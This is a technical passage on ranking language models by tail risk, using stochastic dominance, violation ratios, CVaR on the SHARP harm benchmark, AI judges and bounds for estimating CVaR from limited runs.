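Lowering CVaR at every α can only lower the right-hand side, so the dominant system has the lower average excess over any threshold. Every risk-averse scale is a weighted sum of such excesses plus a constant, so the dominant system also has the lower average on every such scale. It has the lower weighted average of CVaRs too. The dispute over whether a robot agency should rescale its losses or average the tail therefore doesn't affect the ranking when one robot dominates.

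In many pairs of systems, neither dominates the other. The dominant system needs both a mean and a worst case no higher than the other's, so neither A nor B dominates. If losses are normally distributed, it needs a mean and a standard deviation no higher than the other's. First-order dominance is even harder to achieve, because normal losses must then have equal standard deviations. Müller and Wiesel (2026) say in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* that exact dominance is often too demanding. A system with even a tiny chance of losing more than 2 can't dominate A in the first order.

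### Combining eight metrics into one score

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) uses dominance to compare language models, but ranks every model even when the curves cross. Its main experiment measures how far 12 models drift from instructions when answering the same 5,000 examples from the Mix-Instruct dataset. Eight automatic metrics compare each answer with the expected one. BLEU, for instance, measures how much of the wording matches.

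The ranking method combines the metrics by replacing each value with its percentile among all the models' answers, then taking a weighted geometric mean of these percentiles. With equal weights, an answer at the 90th percentile on one metric and the 40th on another scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Higher scores are better, so one minus the score can serve as the loss.

The geometric mean limits how far a good result can make up for a terrible one. An answer at the 1st percentile on one metric and the 100th on the other scores 0.1, whereas the ordinary average of the two is about 0.5. This limit seems sensible when one of the metrics measures threats or insults.

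Percentiles put different metrics on a common scale, but they are harder to defend in a test of tail risk because they discard severity. If the most toxic answer becomes ten times as toxic, its percentile stays the same, and so does every tail average calculated from it. VaR has the same defect.

The geometric mean also ignores dependence between metrics, so two metrics that both measure matching words count the same quality twice. Nitsure and colleagues tried an alternative that scores an answer by the share of all answers it beats on every metric. This agreed somewhat better with ChatGPT's judgments but needed more data to give a stable ranking. It also took an hour and a half to compute, compared with 0.87 seconds for the geometric mean.

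### Forcing a winner when the curves cross

To rank models whose curves cross, they measure how far each model is from dominating the others. Let s be the tail share and T(s) = s × CVaR at level 1 − s, which is the amount the tail contributes to the mean. The second-order violation ratio of model i over model j is

$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \frac{\int_0^1 \max\bigl(T_i(s)-T_j(s),\,0\bigr)^2\,ds}{\int_0^1 \bigl(T_i(s)-T_j(s)\bigr)^2\,ds}$$

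The ratio is 0 if i dominates j and 1 if j dominates i. The ratios for (i, j) and (j, i) add up to 1. The first-order ratio uses VaR in place of T.

An evaluator could declare a winner whenever the ratio is below some threshold, such as 0.25. But Müller and Wiesel warn that thresholds on squared ratios can produce inconsistent results, in which one model beats a second and the second beats a third, but the first doesn't beat the third. Leshno and Levy's older version, which doesn't use squares, avoids this problem. Nitsure and colleagues instead average each model's ratios against all the others and sort the models by that average, which always gives a complete ranking.

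Their method still involves a choice about how much the tail matters. VaR is 2 higher for model A than for model B at 90% of levels and 8 lower at the other 10%. A's first-order ratio over B is therefore 3.6/(3.6 + 6.4) = 0.36, and A wins because the lower ratio wins. A's second-order ratio is 0.61, so B wins under the version meant for risk-averse evaluators, even though B is the model with the rare large losses.

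This happens because T multiplies CVaR by the tail share and the ratio then squares the result, so a gap between the models' averages over the worst 5% counts 1/400 as much as an equal gap between their means. Even if B lost 1,000 once in 1,000 runs, its mean would be 1 and it would still narrowly win. If the ratio used CVaR instead of T, A's ratio would be 0.02 and A would win easily. Both versions give 0 when A truly dominates, so they can disagree only when the curves cross.

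The same thing happens in an example that Nitsure and colleagues use to test their method. Expressed as losses, the first system's results have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the second's have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The second system wins with a ratio of 0.45, although its CVaR at 0.95 is 3.63, compared with 2.06 for the first.

Another problem with averaging over all opponents is that the winner can depend on which other models are included. If we add a model C whose loss is always 2.1, slightly worse than A's, the average second-order ratios become 0.30 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.84 for C, so A overtakes B. A developer could therefore raise its model's rank by entering a slightly worse copy of it.

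### Testing whether a difference is real

The ratios come from a finite number of answers, so chance affects them. Nitsure and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for the estimated ratios, so for large samples the error is approximately normal and shrinks with the square root of the sample size. They estimate the spread of this error by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the ratios 1,000 times, each time on answers drawn at random, with replacement, from the sample.

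They then test every pair of models. With many tests, some differences will look significant by chance, so they divide the permitted 5% error rate by 144, the square of the number of models. The final ranking is based on how many of these tests each model wins.

The theorem assumes bounded scores and independent samples for each model, although all 12 models answered the same prompts. An appendix gives a corrected variance for that case. The tests also don't show whether the ratio weights the tail sensibly. With enough runs, they would confirm B's second-order win over A with near certainty.

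### What the rankings showed

The models date from 2023 or earlier and are long obsolete, so the results are useful only as evidence about the method. The last column shows the second-order ranking computed from scores based on ChatGPT's comparisons of the answers.

| Model | Mean win rate | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, ChatGPT scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
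| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Vicuna | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Koala | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Dolly v2 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Moss 6B | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| MPT-7B Instruct | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| MPT-7B | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |

Flan-T5 ranks sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic, but close to last in the other rankings. It does somewhat better, at eighth, if each metric gets its own first-order ranking and the eight rankings are combined. Nitsure and colleagues say its win rate is high because win rates measure how often a model wins but not how badly it fails. For example, B beats A in 90% of runs.

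It is less clear whether Flan-T5 is a case where ranking by the tail contradicts ranking by the mean, because the paper defines mean win rate in two ways and does not make clear which one it used for the table. One definition counts how many models have a lower average score, which amounts to ranking by the mean when there is only one combined score. The other counts the prompts on which a model beats all its rivals. The paper has no separate ranking by the mean.

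The second-order ranking also adds little to the first-order one. No model moves by more than two places between them. Each ranking puts 57 of the 66 pairs of models in the same order as the ChatGPT column, compared with 50 for mean win rate. The ChatGPT scores are a poor measure of severity, because a tie counts as zero whether both answers are good or both are bad, so a prompt on which every model fails badly lowers no model's score.

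In the toxicity experiment, five models completed about 10,000 toxic prompts and 10,000 non-toxic ones, ten times each. An automatic classifier graded six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, first in the completion alone and then in the prompt and completion together. The table lists the second-order rankings from least to most toxic.

| Prompts and text graded | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | MPT 30B | Falcon 40B |
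|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, completion | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-toxic, completion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| All, completion | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Toxic, prompt and completion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Non-toxic, prompt and completion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| All, prompt and completion | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

With the prompt included, Falcon ranks last on toxic prompts and last on non-toxic prompts, but second on all prompts together. True dominance can't reverse in this way. A model that dominated Falcon on both sets would have a lower average loss on each set by every risk-averse scale, and so a lower average on the two combined. Rankings by violation ratio can reverse, and the percentiles also change when the sets are pooled. But the jump from last to second is large enough that an error in the published table is also possible.

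Nitsure and colleagues conclude from the combined prompts that larger Llama models are more toxic. But the largest Llama ranks first on toxic prompts when the classifier scores the prompt along with the response. The conclusion therefore depends on the mix of prompts and on which text the classifier scores.

### Later rankings by dominance

Some of the same researchers later compared models without combining the metrics. In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) say one model dominates another if their outputs can be paired so that the first model's output is at least as good on every metric in every pair. When no such pairing exists, they look for the pairing with the smallest violations. On nine Mix-Instruct metrics, their ranking agreed with the ChatGPT ranking more closely than the rankings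 from combined scores did.

This is first-order dominance, so it gives no extra weight to bad outcomes. A computational shortcut may also bring it close to comparing means. If one output is worse than another by z on some metric, the penalty is ln(1 + exp(0.2z)), which is 0.60 at z = −1, 0.69 at z = 0 and 0.80 at z = 1. These values lie almost on a straight line, and with a linear penalty only the two models' means matter. On metrics where outputs differ by only a unit or so, the shape of the tail would barely affect the ranking.

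Another group of researchers leaves incomparable systems unranked. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and Schollmeyer, 2022) develops a form of dominance for several metrics at once. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) applies it to text and reports the options that no other option dominates. Under ordinary second-order dominance, those would be A and B in the example above, and adding C would not change the set because A dominates C.

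One study compared human writing with five methods of generating text from the same language model, using 50 prompts, an automatic quality score and ratings from two people. Human text had the highest average on all three measures, and the study's statistical test placed it in the undominated set at the 5% significance level. That result would still hold if one of the 50 prompts came from an unrelated source, but not if two did. The comparison method allows any weighting of the metrics but takes into account the size of differences on a numerical score. With only one such score, it essentially compares means, so an evaluator who cares about the tail would have to build that concern into the score.

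The choice of null hypothesis also matters. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) reports that GPT-4o dominates humans at recognising emotions, in both the first and second order. Its tests rejected the hypothesis that humans dominate GPT-4o and found no significant evidence against the hypothesis that GPT-4o dominates humans. This is weaker than proof of dominance, because a small sample can also fail to reveal a violation. Nitsure and colleagues instead assume that a model does not dominate and require evidence that it does.

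Other evaluators check a few points on the CVaR curve. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) compares language models by their average reward on the worst 25% and worst 12.5% of prompts, which correspond to α = 0.75 and 0.875. Models trained to avoid bad outcomes scored highest at both levels and on a robustness ratio, which divides the average over the worst 25% by the mean. That ratio depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If the mean is 10 and the tail average is 5, the ratio is 50%, but adding 10 to every reward raises it to 75% without changing how the model behaves.

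A model that leads at two levels may still not dominate, because the curves could cross elsewhere. But CVaR at a stated level has a practical advantage over a violation ratio because each model's value doesn't depend on its rivals, as long as the loss scale doesn't either. Abhishek and colleagues rank models by CVaR at α = 0.95. At that level, A scores 2 and B scores 10, and adding C changes neither score. If the evaluator also reports that the curves cross at α = 0.5, readers who care about a different part of the tail can choose for themselves.

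## Ranking eleven language models by their worst 5% of prompts

SHARP ranks language models by CVaR at a single level, α = 0.95. Abhishek and colleagues gave eleven models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts and had three AI judges score every response. They averaged each model's scores over its worst 5% of prompts (about 45). They argue that mean scores hide rare but severe failures. Their results, published in January 2026, include both the mean and CVaR for every model, so readers can check that claim.

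### From a response to a log-risk score

The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and they didn't know which model had written each response. They answered yes-or-no questions and gave ratings from 1 to 10, which SHARP converts to a scale from 0 to 1, so a 7 becomes 6/9, or 0.67. SHARP uses these answers to calculate four scores, where higher is worse: bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability, which concerns whether the response is factually sound.

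The last three scores are root mean squares (the square root of the average squared rating), which give high ratings more weight than an ordinary average does. The bias score is a weighted sum. The share of categories, such as gender or religion, in which the judge finds bias has a weight of 0.35, and the root mean square of the bias's severity and impact has a weight of 0.65. SHARP multiplies the total by up to 1.5 if the bias is explicit or concerns overlapping group identities, and caps the result at 1.

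Suppose a judge finds implicit bias in one of seven categories and rates both severity and impact at 7. The starting score is 0.35 × 1/7 + 0.65 × 0.67 = 0.48. Implicit bias multiplies it by 1.125, which gives 0.54. If the other two judges arrive at 0.3 and 0.2, SHARP combines the three as

$$h = 0.2\,\ln\!\left(\frac{e^{0.54/0.2}+e^{0.3/0.2}+e^{0.2/0.2}}{3}\right) \approx 0.40$$

The ordinary average would be 0.35 and the maximum is 0.54, so the formula leans towards the harshest judge without letting that judge decide alone. If the same response scores 0.3 for fairness, 0.2 for ethics and 0.1 for epistemic reliability, then

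$$H = 1-(0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9) \approx 0.70, \qquad L = -\ln(1-H) \approx 1.20$$

H would be the probability of at least one kind of harm if the four scores were independent probabilities. Abhishek and colleagues do not claim that they are, and treat H as a working score. The ranking uses the log-risk, L, as its loss. L is the sum of four terms, here 0.51 for bias, 0.36 for fairness, 0.22 for ethics and 0.11 for epistemic reliability, so an evaluator can calculate how much each kind of harm contributes to the tail.

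The four scores tend to rise and fall together, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.89 depending on the model, so one offensive sentence can count several times. The correlations are weaker among each model's worst 5% of prompts. The SHARP paper presents this as support for multiplying the scores, but selecting prompts with a high total weakens the correlations anyway, because a prompt that scores low on one kind of harm qualifies only if it scores high on another.

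### Scores, tiers and limits

The table lists the models from lowest to highest CVaR of log-risk. The last column applies CVaR to H instead.

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR of log-risk | 95% interval for CVaR | CVaR of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 | 0.965 |
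| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 | 0.967 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 | 0.984 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 | 0.994 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 5.28 to 6.88 | 0.995 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 6.65 to 9.33 | 0.998 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 | 0.998 |

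These models are no longer the newest. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the test dates from September 2025.

To see which differences between models could be due to chance, Abhishek and colleagues resampled the 901 prompts 10,000 times, using the same resampled prompts for every model, and recalculated the difference in CVaR for each pair. The 95% interval excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs (80%). They did not correct these intervals for making 55 comparisons, so the intervals for a few of the closer pairs may exclude zero by chance.

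Because the other 11 pairs remain unresolved, they recommend sorting models into risk tiers instead of a strict ranking. Two models go in different tiers when their intervals do not overlap. This clearly separates Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose interval ends at 2.00, from the next model, whose interval starts at 3.15. In the middle of the table, the tiers have no clear boundaries. GPT-4o's interval overlaps those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. Gemini 1.5 Pro's interval also overlaps those three, but it does not overlap GPT-4o's.

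They also suggest that a buyer set a maximum CVaR and exclude every model above it. With a limit of 4, the first five models in the table qualify. If the buyer requires the whole interval to be below the limit, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro qualify.

### Testing the claim that the mean hides the tail

No pair in the table fits the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails. CVaR differs at least twofold in 18 of the 55 pairs, but the means in those pairs are at least 2.85 times apart. Among the six pairs with means within 10% of each other, the largest difference in CVaR is 13%, between gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large.

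Ranking by the mean and ranking by CVaR also give almost the same order. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are next to each other in both rankings, swap places. Claude has the lower mean and Gemini the lower CVaR, but their intervals overlap on both statistics, so the swap may be chance. The same paper reports that changing α from 0.95 to 0.90 or 0.975 leaves the ranking nearly unchanged. The rank correlation for either change corresponds to one swapped pair, so going from the worst 5% to the worst 10% alters the ranking as much as going to the mean.

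gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth by both the mean and CVaR, although an appendix presents them as a case in which considering the tail reverses a decision. The 95% interval for the difference between their CVaRs, −0.23 to 1.25, includes zero, so the test did not separate them.

The paper also says that CVaR separates the models much more than the mean does. This is true in absolute terms, since the CVaRs span a range of 6.7 and the means a range of 2.0. But tail averages are larger to begin with, and in relative terms the mean separates the models more. The highest mean is about 13.6 times the lowest, compared with 5.0 times for CVaR.

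The rankings agree closely because the models with more harm overall also had more in the tail. If harm were rare enough for the tail to contain all of it, CVaR would be exactly 20 times the mean, as Bourigault and colleagues proved for rare failures, and the two rankings would have to be identical. In SHARP, CVaR is between 3.9 and 10.7 times the mean, so the rankings could have differed.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) provides better evidence that a pass/fail rate hides the tail. Wang tested 21 open-weight models on 10,000 factual questions and graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (complete fabrication). DeepSeek V3.2 and Ministral 14B both made errors on 58.6% of the questions. According to a curve fitted to the more serious errors, each extra point of severity made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and about 13 times rarer for Ministral, so DeepSeek's errors were more often severe.

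That comparison holds the error rate fixed but not the mean severity. A model whose errors are worse will usually have a higher mean severity too, so an evaluator could notice the difference without CVaR. The fitted slope is also fragile. Across the 21 models, its rank correlation with a simpler measure, the proportion of errors that were severe, was only 0.13.

### What the tail average adds

CVaR barely changes SHARP's ranking, but comparing it with the mean shows how concentrated each model's harm is. The worst 5% of prompts account for 54% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean log-risk but only 19% of Llama 3.1 405B's. Fixing Claude's responses to its worst 5%, about 45 prompts, would therefore more than halve its mean, while doing the same for Llama would lower its mean by only about a fifth. Llama's mean log-risk over its other 95% of prompts is 1.83, which is worse than Claude's over its worst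 5%.

The main type of harm also differs between the average and the tail. All eleven models have their worst mean score in epistemic reliability. In the worst 5% of prompts, bias contributes most for eight models and epistemic reliability for the other three (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o). A developer looking only at the means would start with factual errors, but for most of these models, working on bias first would do more to improve the worst responses.

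A buyer can also use CVaR as a limit. Under the guarantee described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean log-risk in use is at most 1.69, even if some prompts become 20 times as common as in the test. The test mean alone gives a looser limit of 0.158 × 20, or about 3.2. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two limits are 8.4 and 43.

However, a limit on the mean would work nearly as well as a CVaR limit for choosing among these eleven models. A mean limit of 0.6 admits the same five models as a CVaR limit of 4. Only CVaR limits between 3.50 and 3.78 produce a selection that no mean limit can, because they admit Gemini 1.5 Pro and exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

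### Why the scale of the score matters

H and L put any two responses in the same order, because L rises whenever H does. They can still rank two models differently. Suppose each model's tail consists of two responses:

| Tail | H scores | Average H | Average L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.980 | 3.91 |
| Second model | 0.95, 0.999 | 0.975 | 4.95 |

The first model is worse by average H, but the second is worse by average L. On the H scale, 0.999 is barely worse than 0.98, but the logarithm turns that gap into a difference of 3. Averages depend on the distances between scores, so ranking models by the mean or CVaR can give different results on the two scales. A ranking by VaR would stay the same, because a quantile stays at the same response when the scale changes.

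The ranking in SHARP's results also depends on the scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower CVaR than Qwen3 on the log scale (3.87 against 3.90) but a higher one on the H scale (0.971 against 0.967). DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large also swap places when ranked by mean H instead of mean log-risk.

Abhishek and colleagues prefer the log scale because values of H cluster near the maximum of 1. Ten of the eleven models have a CVaR of H between 0.962 and 0.998, while their CVaRs of log-risk run from 3.50 to 8.40. The wider spread makes the models easier to tell apart, but it depends on the judgment that a rise in H from 0.99 to 0.999 is as bad as a rise from 0 to 0.9. A user might reasonably think that a response at 0.99 is already about as harmful as a response can be.

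The paper describes both scores as ordinal, meaning that only their order carries information. This is a cautious description of ratings by AI judges, but under it an evaluator can justify only VaR, not CVaR, which is an average.

A constant in the formula also affects the results. A score of exactly 1 would make the log-risk infinite, so SHARP adds one millionth inside the logarithm, which caps the contribution of each kind of harm at 13.8. If all three judges give one response the maximum bias score, that response can add about 0.3 to a model's CVaR, roughly the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a constant of one thousandth, the cap would be 6.9.

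Some responses did score this close to 1. In Llama 3.3 70B's tail, bias contributes about 3.45 to the average log-risk. The average bias score in that tail can't be higher than 0.883, the model's CVaR for bias. If every response there had scored 0.883, bias would have contributed only 2.1, so some must have scored much closer to 1.

Few safety tests grade severity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers say whether each step up the scale represents an equal increase in harm. SHARP's designers chose weights such as 0.35 and 0.65 themselves and present them as preferences that other users may change.

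### AI judges

Two of the ranked models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also judges, and Claude ranked first. The formula that combines the judges' scores limits the effect of favouritism by any one judge. If two judges agree on a score and the third gives zero, the combined score is at most 0.08 below what it would have been if all three had agreed. Adding 0.08 to each of Claude's average scores in the tail would raise its CVaR to roughly 2.2, still far below the next model's 3.50. Favouritism by one judge is therefore unlikely to explain Claude's lead. All three judges could still share a preference, such as one for the way newer models phrase their answers.

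Abhishek and colleagues repeated the ranking, leaving out one judge at a time. Dropping GPT-5.1 left the ranking unchanged, while dropping either of the others changed the order of three pairs of models, judging by the rank correlation of 0.89. The choice of judge therefore affected the ranking more than the choice between mean and CVaR did. The tail average also depends on which prompts produced the worst responses, and the judges agreed only moderately about this, with average rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.70.

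The judges' instructions also affect the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, a 2026 study of six models, tested 12 versions of the prompt given to a judge. For requests involving copyright, the share of responses marked harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but models in the middle sometimes swapped.

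SHARP has no human ratings to check its AI judges against. Wang compared AI judges with human graders and kept every model from judging itself. Three people graded 519 answers without knowing which model had written them. The human and AI grades ranked 15 models similarly by the slope of their severity tails, with a correlation of 0.89. But a manual audit found that 33.5% of the answers that AI judges had graded 2, a moderate error, deserved a lower grade. AI judges may therefore be more reliable for comparing models than for deciding whether a model is below a fixed limit.

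### Refusals, single responses and the choice of prompts

A refusal contains little that a judge could mark as harmful, so a model that declined every prompt would have a CVaR near zero. SHARP does not measure usefulness, and its scores can't show how much of a model's low risk comes from refusing. An evaluator who sets a limit on CVaR also needs a minimum standard of helpfulness, or the limit will favour models that avoid sensitive subjects.

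SHARP collected one response to each prompt, so if a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt one time in ten, the test will probably miss it. Resampling the prompts can't reveal it either. The choice of prompt explains 25.8% of the variation in log-risk and the choice of model 13.9%. The remaining 60.3% mixes chance with real differences in how models handle particular prompts, and separating the two would require several responses to each prompt.

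Some evaluators test several versions of each item. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) reports a worst-case score that averages the worst result for each item, on a scale where higher is safer. GPT 5.6 Sol and GLM 5 have similar average scores, 83.70 and 82.91, but their worst-case scores are further apart, at 65.35 and 61.42. The worst-case score covers every item, while SHARP's CVaR uses one version of each item and averages only the worst items, so a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

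The 901 prompts are mostly in English and reflect Western concerns. The worst 5% also depends on the mix of prompts. If the designers had added another 901 prompts that were harmless for every model, the worst 5% of the larger set would be the worst 10% of the original one. This would halve every model's mean and reduce its CVaR by at most half.

Changing the benchmark can also change the ranking. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by their rate of unsafe responses under different combinations of benchmark and scoring method. Six models hardly moved. The seven in the middle moved much more, and one of them, a model specialised in finance, moved across nine places.

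### A case where the tail does change the order

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents in which CVaR and the mean give different answers. The agents had to download trade records from a simulated service that returned errors, duplicates and misleading rows, then submit a clean set. Each of eight models completed 50 runs, ten on each of five tasks. The loss is 0 for a perfect set of records and 1 for a useless one. The tail is the worst 20% of runs (α = 0.8).

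| Model | Mean loss | CVaR at 0.8 | Worst run | Runs losing 0.1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.070 | 0.280 | 1.000 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.076 | 0.201 | 0.213 | 60% |

GPT-5 has a slightly lower mean loss and more runs that are nearly perfect, but Claude Haiku 4.5 has a clearly lower CVaR. GPT-5's ten worst runs account for 80% of its total loss, compared with 53% for Claude. On the other 40 runs, the average loss is 0.018 for GPT-5 and 0.045 for Claude. Someone who checks every result and can repeat a failed run might prefer GPT-5, while someone who uses the results unchecked has good reason to prefer Claude.

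Zhang and colleagues had to repair the benchmark before the models could be compared. Originally, the software around the model handled the errors and removed the duplicates, so different models submitted identical data. The original scoring method also gave invented records the same score as correct ones. CVaR computed from these scores would have been as uninformative as the mean.

The reversal is based on ten runs per model, and the published confidence intervals cover only the mean. If GPT-5's loss in one run had been 0.2 instead of 1, its CVaR would have been 0.200, just below Claude's.

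## Estimating the worst outcomes from a limited number of runs

The comparison of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 was short of data, as estimates of tail averages usually are. If an evaluator runs a system 1,000 times, all 1,000 losses help estimate the mean, but only 50 fall in the worst 5% and ten in the worst 1%.

### How many runs a tail average needs

The usual estimate of CVaR applies the reserve formula to the n observed losses:

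$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \min_t \left\{\, t + \frac{1}{n(1-\alpha)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(L_i-t,\,0) \right\}$$

Suppose the evaluator already knew the true VaR and used it as t. The expression in brackets would then be a constant plus an average of n independent terms, with a variance of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\max(L-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha,\,0)\bigr)}{n(1-\alpha)^2}$$

In practice the evaluator has to search for t, but in a large sample this hardly changes the result, because the expression is nearly flat around its minimum. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) proves that the estimation error becomes approximately normal as the sample grows, with a variance calculated from the same excess over VaR.

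For a smooth distribution, the variance also equals (s² + αd²)/(n(1 − α)), where s is the standard deviation of the losses in the tail and d is the gap between CVaR and VaR. The denominator is the expected number of runs in the tail. Going from the worst 5% to the worst 1% therefore cuts that number to a fifth, and s and d may change too.

If losses are exponential with mean m, s and d both equal m. At α = 0.95, the variance of the CVaR estimate is then 1.95/0.05 = 39 times that of the estimated mean. CVaR is also about four times as large as the mean, so relative to the square of the quantity being estimated, the variance is only about 2.4 times as high. An evaluator therefore needs about 2.4 times as many runs to estimate CVaR with the same percentage error as the mean. At α = 0.99, the variance is 199 times as high, and the evaluator needs about 6.3 times as many runs. With 1,000 runs,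 the standard error is 3% of the mean, 5% of CVaR at 0.95 and 8% of CVaR at 0.99.

If failures are rare enough to all fall within the tail that CVaR averages over, CVaR is a fixed multiple of the mean and takes no more runs to estimate. Both may still need many runs. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-run test without a failure, and both estimates are then zero.

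The variance formula fails for very heavy tails. *Asymptotic Normality of the Conditional Value-at-Risk based Pickands Estimator* (2024) separates the condition for a finite CVaR from the condition for the normal approximation. For a Pareto distribution, CVaR is finite if the tail index is above 1, but the normal approximation needs a finite variance, which requires an index above 2. Between 1 and 2, CVaR is finite but the error in estimating it has no finite variance. An evaluator may not notice, because any sample still produces a finite standard error. Resampling the data, as SHARP's designers did with their 901 prompts, doesn't fix this because it can only reuse losses that have already occurred.

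### The usual estimate is too low on average

The reserve formula also shows which way the estimate tends to err. Let v be the true VaR. The estimate is the lowest value over all t, so it can't be higher than the value at t = v:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha \;\le\; v + \frac{1}{n(1-\alpha)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(L_i-v,\,0)$$

The right-hand side, averaged over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn, equals the true CVaR, so the estimate on the left is on average too low, or at best exactly right. Searching for t fits the threshold to the chance features of one sample, which can only lower the estimate and make the system look safer.

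For exponential losses with a mean of 1, we can calculate the bias exactly. The true CVaR at 0.95 is 4.00.

| Runs | Runs in the tail | Average estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3.60 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.90 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.99 | 0.20 |

The bias shrinks in proportion to the number of runs, but the random error shrinks only with the square root of that number, so by 1,000 runs the bias is negligible by comparison. The bias shrinks more slowly when the threshold falls at a jump in the losses. Suppose a pass/fail system fails in exactly 5% of runs. Its CVaR at 0.95 is 1, and no estimate can exceed 1, so samples with fewer than 5% failures lower the average estimate and samples with more failures cannot offset them. After 1,000 runs the estimate is still about 5% too low on average.

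### Bounds that hold for any distribution

A regulator may want an upper bound that the true CVaR will exceed at most 5% of the time, whatever the shape of the tail. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives such a bound for independent runs whose losses can't exceed a known maximum, b.

They start from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution can stray from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of losses at or below any given size is no more than ε lower than the observed share, where

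$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.039. The ceiling is the CVaR of the worst distribution allowed by the inequality, in which a probability of ε is moved from the smallest losses to b. In the tail, the mildest 3.9 percentage points of probability drop out and 3.9 points are added at the maximum. Thomas and Learned-Miller write the ceiling as a sum of reweighted losses. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) shows that this sum equals the CVaR of a shifted distribution, which is easier to interpret.

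Suppose 1,000 chatbot responses have harm scores between 0 and 1. The worst 5% average 0.3, and the worst 1.13% average 0.6. The ceiling is

$$\frac{0.0387 \times 1 + 0.0113 \times 0.6}{0.05} \approx 0.91$$

That is three times the estimate. At α = 0.99 the tail is narrower than ε, so the ceiling is 1 regardless of the responses. The evaluator would need about 15,000 responses before the ceiling could fall below 1, compared with about 600 at α = 0.95.

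Some of this caution is unavoidable, because a sample can miss rare failures. Even if all 1,000 responses had scored zero, the true rate of harmful responses could be as high as 0.3%, since a sample that clean would still occur about 5% of the time at that rate. The CVaR would then be at most 0.003/0.05 = 0.06, whereas the general ceiling for the same sample is 0.77. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) makes the same criticism in theoretical terms. It describes the Thomas and Learned-Miller bounds as very sharp in practice but their dependence on the confidence level as suboptimal.

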